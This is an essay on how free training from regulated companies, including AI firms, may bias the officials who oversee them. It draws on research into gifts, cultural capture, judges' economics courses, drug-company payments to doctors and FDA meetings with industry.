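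By this reasoning, the overseer should ask why she saw only five passes. If the engineer was free to show as many as he had, he probably had no more than five, and a system that fails fifteen tests out of twenty is almost certainly unsafe. She should keep the odds that the system is safe near even only if he would have shown five however many it passed, perhaps because the slide had no room for more.

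People are less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. An official on a training course gets little such feedback, because she may never find out what the teacher left out.

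The argument also fails when the listener doesn't know what the company could have shown her. An official new to AI may not know that the engineer ran twenty tests. She may never have heard of a whole class of test, such as one that checks whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. An experienced inspector can draw conclusions from what the company leaves out, but is less likely to need an introductory course. Even if an official notices that a result is missing, the reason may be that the company never ran the test. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), which applies the same theory to markets, treats costly testing as a separate problem for this reason.

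Governments could test how sceptical their officials are by showing two groups the same five passes, telling one group that they were drawn at random and the other only that the company chose them. If the second group's estimates stayed near even odds, officials would be discounting the company's examples properly, and selective teaching would be much less of a threat.

### A free course as a gift

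People often feel that they should return a favour, even one they didn't ask for. An official who feels this way about a free course might return the favour by giving the company the benefit of the doubt, to the public's detriment.

*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) tested this kind of obligation in a laboratory. Each decision maker earned a fixed wage for choosing between two producers' products on behalf of a client. The products were simple lotteries, so anyone could work out which was better. Before the choice, one producer could keep a token or give it to the decision maker, who would then receive two. The producer decided before learning how good its product was, so the gift carried no information about quality. The players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so they could not hope for future rewards.

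Without gifts, decision makers chose the product their clients preferred 92 percent of the time. After a gift, they chose the giver's product about twice as often as without one. Almost half chose it even when it was clearly worse, compared with less than 10 percent when gifts were impossible. They understood why the producer had sent the gift. They favoured the giver less when buying for themselves, which is worrying for government because officials spend and decide on other people's behalf.

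Decision makers also punished producers that could have given a gift and didn't. When such a producer had the better product, its chance of being selected fell from more than 90 percent to less than 60 percent. If the same happens in government, a company might feel it has to offer free training once officials expect it.

*All Gifts Large and Small* (2003), a paper on drug companies and doctors, argues that gifts of negligible value can influence people in ways they do not always realise. In the laboratory, by contrast, decision makers estimated quite accurately how far they had strayed from their clients' wishes, although they thought other people were more affected than they were. Officials who sincerely say a course didn't influence them could therefore be right, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on their word.

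But a course may not feel like a gift. The agency saves the money, while the official may see a compulsory class as a chore. The participants in the experiment also had no professional duty to the client and no colleagues checking their work. And if several companies train the same officials, the officials have little reason to favour one over another, though they might still be more lenient towards the whole industry.

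Courses also differ from tokens because they contain information. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a 2003 paper by Jason Dana and George Loewenstein on why studies of real business gifts cannot separate the possible reasons that gifts work. A doctor who prescribes a company's drug after attending its conference may feel grateful, hope for another invitation or have learned something useful. An experiment with training could separate gratitude from learning. Some officials would take a course knowing that the company had provided it, while others would take the same course believing that their own agency had paid for it. If both groups then judged the company alike, gratitude would not be the explanation.

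### Coming to see the company as "us"

Officials can also absorb an industry's worldview from the people they spend time with. Engstrom (2013) calls this "the creeping colonization of ideas". According to Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), this cultural capture works because regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, look up to or know.

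Much of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments on people who were not regulators. In a Swiss army training programme for officers, participants trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Training people together can evidently make them a group. In another experiment, researchers gave some people a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Other players then offered the people with stars more money in a bargaining game.

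Kwak illustrates the influence of relationships by quoting the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a 2009 meeting with US Treasury officials feeling more sympathy for them. "I have been corrupted, a little," Waldman wrote. Kwak went to a similar meeting a few months later, and the only material benefit he mentions is cookies.

Status may matter most for AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had to decide whether banks could use new statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Kwak argues that regulators who might not have followed the mathematics had to choose between an old method that everyone knew was wrong and a new one that famous economists supported. An official judging whether a safety test is good enough could be in the same position if the only experts she has met are the company's own brilliant, well-paid staff.

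Kwak's most vivid example from a real regulator is in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), a blog post about the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs. In an email, the head of the team for complex mortgage securities described the typical defendant as one of the "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for people like oneself. He concedes that the agency might have lost the broader case that one of its lawyers wanted to bring, so the email is evidence of the official's attitude but doesn't establish that it decided the outcome.

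Kwak writes in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that cultural capture is hard to prove, mainly because it is hard to tell apart from ordinary ideology. Bank regulators may have been honestly persuaded that free markets served the public. Social pressure can also work against industry. People who join the EPA often identify with protecting the environment, and an official who thinks of herself as a watchdog may enjoy a company's workshop without becoming more lenient towards the company.

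Cultural capture should be strongest after long, face-to-face programmes, because a short online course offers few chances to make friends. It should also affect matters the course never covered. For example, an official who took a class on writing prompts might become more lenient towards the company in a dispute over its handling of personal data. If her views changed only on the subjects she was taught, the content of the lessons would explain the change better than the people she met.

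### Which danger comes to mind first

People tend to think a danger more likely when they can easily recall an example of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A training course supplies such examples. If it begins with criminals who misuse chatbots, an overseer may put criminals at the top of her own list of threats. She might have time to investigate only two or three dangers, and never examine whether the company released the model too early.

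Wei and colleagues classify this as agenda-setting, which includes emphasising some problems over others and framing them in ways that suit the industry. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of their 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. The interviews are evidence of what experts believe companies do, but much weaker evidence of how officials' thinking changes. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge on how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. An official who has learned to think of safety as an engineering problem may look to engineers rather than the law for the solution.

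Public interest groups frame risks too. Wagner cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how vivid claims about environmental dangers, often from these groups, can spread until the public demands urgent action on trivial risks. An official who has heard only from campaigners may therefore also have a distorted list of risks in mind, and a company course could make it more balanced. The law may also specify what she inspects, regardless of which risks come to mind first.

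A cheap experiment could test the effect of framing. Two groups of officials could take the same lessons about risks in different orders, and a month later each official could write a threat model for an unfamiliar system. If the risks taught first were no more prominent in the threat models than the rest, the order of teaching would not matter much.

### Getting used to one company's product

Training in how to use AI could affect oversight even when nobody mentions regulation. Someone who learns about AI through ChatGPT may come to see its behaviour as normal for AI. If she later moves into procurement or inspection, she will notice when another product lacks a feature she is used to, but she may be less likely to notice a weakness that both products share. For example, if her usual chatbot never indicates how certain its answers are, she may not think to require this of any vendor.

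The evidence that free training can change an official's judgement is mostly indirect. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said AI companies can set default standards and ways of measuring AI that do not reflect the public interest. Wagner's 300-page draft regulation is a similar case, because it started from one company's habits. Neither shows that using a chatbot for a few months changes how an official tests one.

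Familiarity could just as easily make officials more critical. A caseworker who has used a chatbot every day for a year has probably seen it invent facts, and may judge it more harshly than a colleague who has only watched a demonstration. To find out which effect is stronger, a government could train some officials on one company's product and others on several, then ask both groups to test a system that neither had used. If the first group found as many faults as the second, including faults that its usual product doesn't have, familiarity with a single product would be harmless.

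### Telling learning from capture

An official who changes her mind after seeing good evidence has learned something, even if a company supplied the evidence and benefits from her new opinion. Kwak treats argument and evidence as uncontroversial ways for an industry to make its case. Influence is any change the company causes in an official's judgement, and learning is the part of that change that the evidence justifies. A useful test must therefore check whether her judgement follows the evidence.

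One way to check whether the overseer who was 88 percent confident after five passes is still open to evidence is to show her the other fifteen results, which her teacher left out. If eight of them are failures, her confidence that the system is safe should fall to well under 1 percent. If it does, the selective lesson misled her, but she still responds to evidence. If she stays near 88 percent and can't explain why, something other than the test results is probably keeping her confident.

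Another check is to give officials who have taken a company's course an inspection file that describes a safety failure, with that company's name on half the copies and a rival's on the rest. If they judged the company that trained them more leniently on the same evidence, that would suggest gratitude or loyalty. A similar group who had not taken the course should review the same files, in case officials already had a good reason to trust one company more.

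Neither check would reveal a danger she never thought of. To find one, someone should ask her what could go wrong with a system before showing her any list of risks, then compare her answer with one from experts who have no stake in the company. If her answer and the syllabus both leave out a whole category of harm that officials who didn't take the course think of, the course has probably narrowed the range of risks she considers.

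An official who fails one of these checks has biased or incomplete judgement, but regulatory capture also requires a bad policy. A bad result alone doesn't show that the policy was wrong. Kwak compares such a result to an American football team taking a sensible gamble and failing. It is fair to judge a decision by whether it made sense given what officials could have known at the time.

Kwak doubts that experiments of this kind are practical for regulatory policy. They should be easier for training, because courses have start dates and limited places. A government could decide by lottery which officials attend first, then give the same case files to officials who have taken the course and officials still waiting. Getting complete test results for the files would be harder, since the company that taught the course may be the only one that has them.

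## Has sponsored teaching changed decisions in courts and medicine?

Between 1976 and 1998, US federal judges could take a free economics course of at least two weeks, with a stay at a beachside hotel included. Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of it, and almost half of all federal judges attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) compared the judges' decisions before and after the course. After attending, appeals court judges voted against labour and environmental regulators more often, and trial judges sent more convicted defendants to prison.

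The study is the best available evidence that a short, sponsored course can change what public officials decide. Research on drug companies and doctors covers far more people but does not easily separate cause from coincidence. A randomised trial in Pakistan avoids that problem, and its results suggest that teaching can also improve officials' judgement.

### Who paid for the judges' course

Henry Manne, a leading figure in law and economics, organised the course. The movement applies economic analysis to legal questions, and its followers tended to be sceptical of regulation. According to The Intercept (2018), *The Washington Post* reported in 1980 that 105 companies, including Exxon, Ford, Pfizer and U.S. Steel, had funded the centre behind the course. Companies of that size almost always have a case before some federal judge.

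Manne raised money by appealing to companies' interest in antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and mergers. He wrote to eleven large corporations. Ten sent $10,000 within a few weeks, and the eleventh paid soon afterwards. But the centre invited every federal judge and gave out places in the order applications arrived, partly so that nobody could accuse it of recruiting judges whom a donor had picked.

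Classes ran six days a week, often for up to 13 hours a day. They covered supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The lecturers included conservatives such as Milton Friedman and liberals such as Paul Samuelson, and Ash and colleagues write that nothing in the programme fell outside economics as a discipline. But George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to safe topics. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," Priest wrote. The course therefore taught sound lessons with a chosen emphasis.

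Many judges loved the course, including future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists held "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". Although he rejected those views, he said the teaching had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

The organisers did not promise that the teaching would change verdicts. Henry Butler, a former director, used to tell departing judges that if they were doing their jobs right, "there really should not be many different results in your cases".

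### Separating the course from the judges who chose it

Ash and colleagues compared judges who attended in different years. They left out judges who never attended, because differences between attendees and non-attendees might not have come from the course. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go, and a judge who volunteers for two weeks of market economics may already favour business.

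Suppose Judge A takes the course in 1980 and Judge B, on the same court, takes it in 1984. Between 1979 and 1982, the share of A's votes against regulators rises from 30 to 50 percent, while B's rises from 30 to 34 percent. B hasn't taken the course by 1982, so B's four-point rise reflects whatever else was changing on that court. Subtracting it from A's 20-point rise leaves 16 points that the course could explain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Ash and colleagues applied it to all the attending judges at once and also used judges who had already taken the course as a comparison.

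Courts assign most cases at random, so judges A and B should face similar ones. But if A signed up in 1980 because he was losing patience with regulators, his votes might have changed even without the course. This is less of a problem because the course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s. Judges who applied late had to wait for another session, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

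These are the study's main estimates. A standard deviation is a measure of how much opinions typically differ from one another.

| Outcome | Change after the course | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal judges' opinions | Up about 0.36 standard deviations within six years | Close to zero in the long run |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 16 to 17 percentage points | Statistically significant, but an earlier trend casts some doubt |
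| Appeal judges' conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | Up 30 points within six years, 5 points in the long run | Small sample, and the long-run figure could be chance |
| Appeal judges' conservative votes in other cases | Up 2 to 6 points | Could be chance |
| Trial judges' use of prison after a conviction | Up 6 points | Statistically significant |
| Length of trial judges' sentences | Up about 20 percent | Borderline |

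The second row matters most for AI because it concerns decisions about regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The estimate is imprecise, since the data for the first six years after the course are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 3 to 29 points.

### How far to trust the result

Votes on the agencies also show a trend in the three years before judges attended, which could mean that some were already turning against regulators when they signed up. The trend disappears under several reasonable changes to the method, but Ash and colleagues accept that they can't rule this explanation out. The estimate also depends on counting every judge equally in each year, and no longer holds if courts and periods with more cases count for more.

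The effect on language is less certain. It is not significant when the comparison includes judges who never attended, although the results for agencies and prison sentences still hold. This is possibly because the judges who never attended were learning law and economics from other sources, and learning it faster. Judges who took the course also did not start using more statistical terms, so they seem to have learned the concepts of economics but not its methods for checking them.

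Cao (2020), in *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court*, applied the same before-and-after method to trial judges' rulings in regulatory cases and found no significant effect. Her data were too limited to detect a modest effect, so this is weak evidence against the course's influence, but it leaves open whether the result for appeal judges applies to trial judges. Cao also found that judges from law schools with a strong law and economics tradition used more economic reasoning, so a mid-career course may matter less than years of earlier education.

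Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply the course's estimated long-run effect on judges who attended, a 5-point increase, by the 40 percent who did, which gives 2 points of the 20-point rise. But the margin of error on the 5-point estimate includes zero, so the true share could be much larger than a tenth, or nothing.

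There is little sign that the donors got what Manne had offered them. The short-run antitrust estimates come from only about 100 cases and are too noisy to show a clear effect. Prison sentences became more common, although the course gave criminal law little attention. The judges may have absorbed the general idea of deterrence, that harsher punishment can make up for a low chance of getting caught. They may also have come to share the outlook of the conservative economists they had spent two weeks with.

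Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs. After the course, judges' use of prison rose by a statistically insignificant 5 points for drug crimes and by 8 points for other crimes. Ash and colleagues think the rises differed because judges were following the content of the lessons. But the estimates are so imprecise that the true effects may be the same.

The study also doesn't settle whether the judges learned something or lost their independence. Ash and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this training. That suggests better reasoning, at least in antitrust. But later judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions any more often than before. Whether more votes against the Environmental Protection Agency were good for the public depends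 on whether the agency had been overreaching, which the voting figures can't show.

### Free trips for doctors

The judges' sponsors were paying to promote a way of thinking, whereas drug companies that teach doctors usually want to sell a particular product. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, Orlowski and Wateska (1992) studied prescribing after companies invited doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to symposiums at sunny resorts. They tracked two drugs, each for 22 months before its symposium and 17 months afterwards. Doctors could give these drugs only to hospital patients, so the pharmacy's records captured their use.

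Prescribing of the two drugs roughly tripled, according to the systematic review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017). The doctors insisted that the trips had made no difference, unlike the people in Malmendier and Schmidt's laboratory, who knew roughly how biased they were. The pharmacy records are hard evidence of decisions, but they cover only two drugs, and the totals don't show which doctors changed their prescribing. The trips also combined a holiday with a lesson, and the figures can't separate the effects of the two.

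The evidence on smaller favours is less consistent. The same review describes research on doctors' requests to add drugs to a formulary, the list of drugs a hospital stocks. Doctors who had taken a company's money to attend symposia or do research asked for its drugs more often than other doctors, even after the researchers allowed for many differences between the doctors. Company-paid lunches and dinners were not significantly linked to such requests.

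### Why paid doctors are different anyway

Drug and device companies in the United States must report what they give doctors. These records are public and begin with payments made in 2013, and researchers can match them to the doctors' prescriptions. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) examined 725,169 people who prescribed drugs under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. About 47 percent had received something from industry in 2013, and the median amount among them was $138. Within medical specialties, doctors who received more tended to have higher prescribing costs.

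A pattern like this can arise even if the money has no effect. Companies have good reason to target doctors who already prescribe a lot, and doctors may accept invitations because they are interested in a drug. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that doctors who go to sales pitches may already want to change what they prescribe, so it is not very surprising when they do.

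*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021) compared 102,590 doctors, matched on their characteristics. Doctors who had received payments connected with long-acting insulin in 2016 had about 58 more prescription claims for it in 2017 than doctors who hadn't. But most of that gap already existed in 2016, because the change in claims per doctor from 2016 to 2017 differed by only 2.4 between the groups.

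The payments may have had a larger effect than 2.4 claims, though probably one much smaller than 58. If a doctor accepted a meal in January 2016 and prescribed more insulin for the rest of that year, the comparison would include the increase in her starting point. It would also miss any increase caused by payments in earlier years.

Adjusting for doctors' opinions can create a different problem by removing part of the effect being studied. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), another systematic review, describes a survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists. Those who more frequently ate company food relied more on sales representatives for information about new drugs. The link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how useful doctors thought the representatives were. Perhaps doctors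 who value representatives meet them more often, and so eat more of their food. But if the food made the representatives seem useful, the adjustment removed part of the food's effect.

The best solution is to assign the teaching by lottery. Where that is impossible, researchers can follow the same doctors before and after a first payment and compare them with similar doctors who receive one later, much as Ash and colleagues did with judges. They can also study the effects of a change that doctors did not choose, such as a hospital's ban on sales visits. *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (2023) cites several studies designed to isolate cause and concludes that they strongly suggest payments change prescribing.

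According to the same paper, most of this research concerns doctors who switch between drugs that work equally well. Such a switch may waste money without hurting the patient. Medicine therefore offers fairly strong evidence that industry's favours affect decisions, but much weaker evidence about how often they harm the public.

### Officials who learned to ask for better evidence

Teaching can also make officials harder to mislead. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) ran a randomised trial with about 200 recruits to Pakistan's elite civil service. The paper calls them deputy ministers, but they were still at the training academy. Each recruit stated a preference for either *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook on telling cause from correlation, or *Mindsight*, a self-help book. A lottery then assigned the books, with odds that depended on the recruit's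 preference.

Both groups wrote two essays on their book, one summarising it and one applying it to their jobs. Four months later, each group watched a lecture by its book's author and discussed it in a workshop. The work counted towards their grades, and the best essays won prizes. Both groups therefore received similar attention and rewards, so any difference between them should come from what they learned.

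The econometrics group rated quantitative evidence about 50 percent higher than the self-help group did, but the two groups rated qualitative evidence alike. The econometrics group also scored 0.5 standard deviations higher in the academy's public policy assessment and 0.8 in research methods. The academy set these assessments itself, so the recruits had no reason to answer to please the researchers. Teamwork scores did not change.

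Six months after handing out the books, the researchers asked the recruits to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs. The prompt recommended the labs. The recruits then read a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised people's hourly earnings by 13 percent up to 20 years later. In the econometrics group, the share who chose deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. The increase came entirely from recruits who had expected a smaller benefit, as we would expect if they were responding to the evidence. The self-help group barely changed its beliefs, and a few members moved against the evidence.

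This was an exercise, although officials of similar rank were facing the same choice at the time. The result is also partly to be expected, because a course that praises randomised trials should make people trust the next one they read. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) reports evidence closer to real decisions. Trained officials recommended funding twice as often for policies supported by randomised trials, but no more often for other policies.

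The recruits also became more critical of evidence, offering far more public money for the results of a randomised trial and about a third less for figures that showed only a correlation. An official overseeing AI needs much the same skill when a company presents five successful tests without explaining how it chose them. The Pakistani course taught recruits how to judge evidence from any source, and no company with a product to sell wrote it.

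### A day of finance for utility regulators

In *The Utility of Finance*, a preliminary draft, Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) studied regulators rather than judges or doctors. The regulators were US state utility commissions, which decide how much profit electricity and gas companies may earn for their shareholders. A University of Colorado centre ran an annual week-long workshop for commissioners and their staff, and in 2008 it added one day on finance. The lecturer taught them to estimate a fair return from an investment's risk.

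Azgad-Tromer and Talley analysed more than 800 decisions from 2005 to 2016, when commissions allowed companies an average return of about 10 percent, which was too high by the standards of finance theory. After a commission had sent someone to the finance day, it allowed returns roughly a quarter to half a percentage point lower. Only four of the eight estimates were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. Commissions showed no clear sign of having begun to match returns to risk, which was the point of the lesson, so they may have remembered only that returns were too high.

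Commissions chose whether to attend, so those that went may already have been planning to get tougher. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared them with commissions that had sent people to the workshop but never to the finance day. One researcher, Eric Talley, taught the finance day every year, which gave him a stake in the result. Still, this is a rare study of whether training changes regulators' actual decisions, and the training seems to have cost the regulated companies money.

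### What carries over to AI overseers

The judges learned a general way to decide close cases, which they could apply to pollution, trade unions or fraud. An official who learns to summarise documents with ChatGPT learns nothing similar, so the study of the judges is poor evidence about use training, which is most of what AI companies offer. It's more relevant to policy briefings and oversight training, where a teacher may explain how much proof of safety is enough or when a rule does more harm than good.

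Of the officials who oversee AI, procurement officers are the most like doctors. Both choose between competing products for someone else, and may hear about those products mainly from the sellers. The research on prescribing therefore gives governments reason to worry that a procurement officer trained by one AI company will favour its product. It is much weaker evidence that an inspector would overlook a safety failure, because a doctor who switches between two equivalent drugs doesn't have to ignore any sign of danger.

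Programmes that academics teach and a company helps to fund, such as Apolitical's Google-funded courses, are closest in form to the judges' course. Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded the judges because respected scholars taught it, and that sceptical professionals would have seen through obviously biased material. If so, independent teachers may make a one-sided syllabus more convincing. When an OpenAI employee speaks to EU officials, by contrast, the speaker's interest is obvious and the audience can allow for it.

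OpenAI's Brussels session offered about two hours of teaching, less than one day of the judges' course. Manne's centre also sent the judges reading afterwards and invited them to more events. A short class on AI should have a much smaller effect, unless it leads to similar continued contact.

Judges and doctors also have more personal control over their decisions than officials who draft AI rules. A US trial judge sentences alone, and each of the three judges on an appeal panel has a vote, while a draft rule on AI needs to get past technical staff, lawyers and managers. Ash and colleagues found little evidence that judges who had taken the course influenced colleagues who hadn't. This is reassuring, but it may not carry over to AI oversight, because judges on a panel are all experts in the same field. If only one person on a team understands AI testing, and that person learned about it from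 the company, the rest may have no basis for disagreeing. In the utilities study, a commission counted as trained if it had sent even one member or employee.

Outside review is a better safeguard against decisions that are too strict than against ones that are too lenient. A company that thinks an AI regulator has been too harsh can hire lawyers and appeal. But if the regulator accepts a weak safety test, the company has no reason to complain, and the public may never hear about it.

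Any effect on AI regulators would also be hard to detect. Judges and doctors make so many similar decisions that researchers can find a modest shift. Suppose AI inspectors normally accept half of the safety reports they review, and a company's course raises that to 66 percent, a change as large as the one in the judges' votes. A study would need about 150 decisions by trained inspectors and 150 by untrained ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. An agency that reviewed 20 reports a year would take 15 years to make 300 decisions.

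## What happened when other regulated companies taught their regulators?

Most regulators make too few similar decisions for a study like the one of the judges' course, so the evidence about them comes mainly from individual cases. Antitrust officials, drug regulators, medical boards, police, customs officers and oil-rig inspectors have all learned from companies with a stake in how they did their jobs. What the companies stood to gain is fairly clear in most of these cases, but it is much less clear that the teaching changed a particular decision. The closest link between the two is in medicine, where drug companies paid to attend meetings with regulators about how to test painkillers, and reporters connected those meetings to a new way of running trials.

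### A week of antitrust by the sea

In September 2019, 23 officials who enforce antitrust law in nine countries went to Kona, Hawaii, for a course in economics. Earlier that year, 32 officials from more than 12 countries had taken one in Huntington Beach, California. The Global Antitrust Institute, part of George Mason University's law school, taught both. In July 2020, The New York Times reported that the institute's funders included Google, Amazon and Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones.

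Of the five cases, this one most resembles company training for people who oversee AI. Competition officials can investigate all three funders, and Google also helps pay for the AI courses that Apolitical runs for civil servants.

The courses covered the economic foundations of competition law and how to apply economics to current disputes. Some of the teachers had already taken sides in those disputes. In January 2019 the institute told Australia's competition authority that its preliminary report on digital platforms had "fundamental methodological shortcomings". Joshua Wright, the institute's executive director, and Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, who both taught in Hawaii and California, wrote an article attacking the economic model behind the US government's case against Qualcomm. The teachers' published views on Qualcomm and digital platforms suited the funders, but these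 writings weren't the syllabus, and a professor with strong views can still teach supply and demand fairly.

The Global Antitrust Institute says that it accepts no donation that would limit how it carries out its mission, and that its teaching materials don't need outside approval. It justifies the courses by arguing that officials with a better understanding of economics make better decisions for consumers. All of this may be true, but a donor who already knows what the lecturers think doesn't need to review the lectures and can pay for more officials to hear them.

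Some of the institute's leaders had closer links with Qualcomm. GCR's *Republican congressman spars with Wong Ervin over Qualcomm* (2017) reports that Koren Wong-Ervin, then the institute's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2017 that Chinese and Korean fines against the company had no basis in sound legal theory. Competition Policy International reported that she was leaving to join Qualcomm's legal department that September.

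*Working the Refs*, a 2021 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes an investigation by the inspector general of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The inspector general found that a former senior official, whom Bloomberg Businessweek identified as Wright, had met or tried to meet FTC staff at least six times in spring 2017 to push for a settlement of the agency's lawsuit against Qualcomm. Wright had worked on the case as a commissioner, and the inspector general concluded that he had broken a lifetime ban on lobbying former colleagues about it. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Wright, Qualcomm and the law school did not respond to the watchdog's questions. The case still went to trial, and the episode is not evidence of what foreign officials learned in class.

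The institute says its courses have reached more than 250 foreign judges and over 230 enforcement officials. These attendance figures don't show whether any agency dropped a case or softened a rule. Australia's authority, at least, kept investigating digital platforms, running a further inquiry from 2020 to 2025. The institute was still sending it comments in November 2024 (the last was Lipsky, Ginsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Comment of the Global Antitrust Institute*). This is weak evidence against the courses' influence, because the institute's published totals don't show whether any Australian officials attended.

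A course can also mislead officials about who is teaching them. In a 2024 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division described a foreign official who attended a training event believing that the experts had links to the US government. The official later learned that companies he or she was scrutinising had paid for the event, and that it encouraged officials not to intervene. Kanter did not name the organiser, so readers can't check the story or assume that it concerns George Mason. He was also bringing cases against large technology companies at the time. But if the story is accurate, the official could not take the funders' interests into account during the training.

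The institute's five-day course for enforcement officials resumed in December 2022 after a two-year break. In October 2023 the Global Antitrust Institute and the school's Law & Economics Center held a new course on digital markets for judges. Nearly 60 US federal judges attended antitrust seminars over several years in places such as Hawaii, Florence and Napa, according to public records cited in The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025). Many of those judges were overseeing major antitrust cases when the article appeared. In early 2026 the Law & Economics Center scheduled two courses for state attorneys general, including one on privacy at a resort in Newport Beach.

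Competition officials can also learn elsewhere. Kanter mentioned the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Competition Network, where enforcers exchange expertise. US government departments also help foreign agencies, and the GW Competition Law Center's *Antitrust Enforcement Trends* (2026) describes a forum where some of the people who do this work spoke. These teachers have their own interests, but an official who hears from several of them can more easily notice what the institute leaves out. A week at a resort with lecturers from one school gives officials little exposure to the alternatives.

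### Paying to discuss the test

Starting in 2002, officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, met drug company executives privately at expensive hotels at least once a year to discuss how to test painkillers. WORLD's *Pills and bills* cites a Milwaukee Journal Sentinel report that companies paid up to $35,000 each to send a representative, while officials attended free.

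Two medical professors, Robert Dworkin and Dennis Turk, ran the meetings through IMMPACT, the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials. Thirty or forty people came, as many as 14 of them from companies. They discussed trial methods and tried to agree on statements to publish, so the officials learned from company staff and academics while helping to write standards. *How Big Pharma Peddles Influence*, a summary of Washington Post reporting by the law firm Patrick Malone Law, gives these attendance figures and quotes one professor as saying the intent "was to help everybody develop better drug trials".

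In emails that became public in 2013, the professors were blunter about the money. "They are getting a huge amount for very little money," one organiser wrote of the companies, according to Common Dreams (2013). The benefits he listed included "impact on FDA thinking". This is striking evidence of what the organisers believed they were selling, but it has the same weakness as Richard Olney's letter about the railroads, because an organiser who wants to keep charging companies has every reason to think they are getting their money's worth.

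According to WORLD's account of the newspaper's reporting, the IMMPACT meetings influenced a trial method called enriched enrolment, which can save time and money and make it easier to see whether a drug works. In a common version, every patient takes the drug first. Those who get no relief or can't bear the side effects drop out, and the researchers then randomly assign the rest to continue with the drug or switch to a dummy pill.

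Suppose 200 people with chronic pain start a drug and 80 drop out in the first few weeks. Of the 120 who remain, 60 continue with the drug and 60 switch to a dummy pill. Three months later, 45 of the 60 on the drug (75 percent) still have relief, compared with 24 (40 percent) on the dummy pill. This is good evidence that the drug helps people who respond to it early and can tolerate it.

A doctor with a new patient needs to know that the chance of lasting relief is about 45 percent, because only 60 percent of patients got through the first few weeks and 75 percent of those who then stayed on the drug had relief. The comparison also underestimates side effects, because the patients who suffered most had left before it began. Using the method is still honest if regulators report the early dropouts and allow for them, but drug companies would generally prefer people to remember the 75 percent.

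IMMPACT published its consensus statements in medical journals, where other scientists could criticise them, and a leading FDA official called the group "an essential collaborative effort". Regulators probably needed to hear from companies that had run many pain trials. *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details* (Gaffney, 2014) reported that by February 2014 US senators were pressing the FDA and the professors for details. Showing that the meetings harmed patients would require finding a painkiller that passed an enriched trial, would have failed an ordinary one and left people worse off. It would also require showing that regulators would not have accepted the method without the meetings, since statisticians could have persuaded them on its merits.

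### Factory visits at the regulator's expense

The FDA also has a programme in which companies teach its staff under much tighter limits. Since 1999, its drug centre has sent regulatory project managers, who coordinate the agency's work on drug applications, to see how companies develop and make medicines. Up to five go at a time, and they may watch production and packaging, visit toxicology laboratories, and meet the company's regulatory staff, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA regulatory site tours*. A visit lasts two or three days and often includes daily workshops with people who do similar jobs in industry.

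The companies teach on their own premises, but the FDA pays for the travel. Companies volunteer in response to a public notice, and those that haven't taken part in the previous three years get priority, according to RAPS's *FDA revises MAPP for regulatory project management*. That makes it harder for one company to become the agency's regular teacher. RAPS's *CDER to continue program* says visitors and hosts may share information about managing the regulatory process but not about specific drugs. A visit also counts towards the FDA managers' professional certification, which gives them a reason to go that is unrelated to a company's hospitality.

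The plant tours are not meant "to inspect, assess, judge, or perform a regulatory function", according to The Gold Sheet's *CDER courts invitations for plant tours*. This protects the company, because its employees can answer questions without fear that a careless remark will become evidence. It also protects the agency, because no one can present a friendly tour as an inspection.

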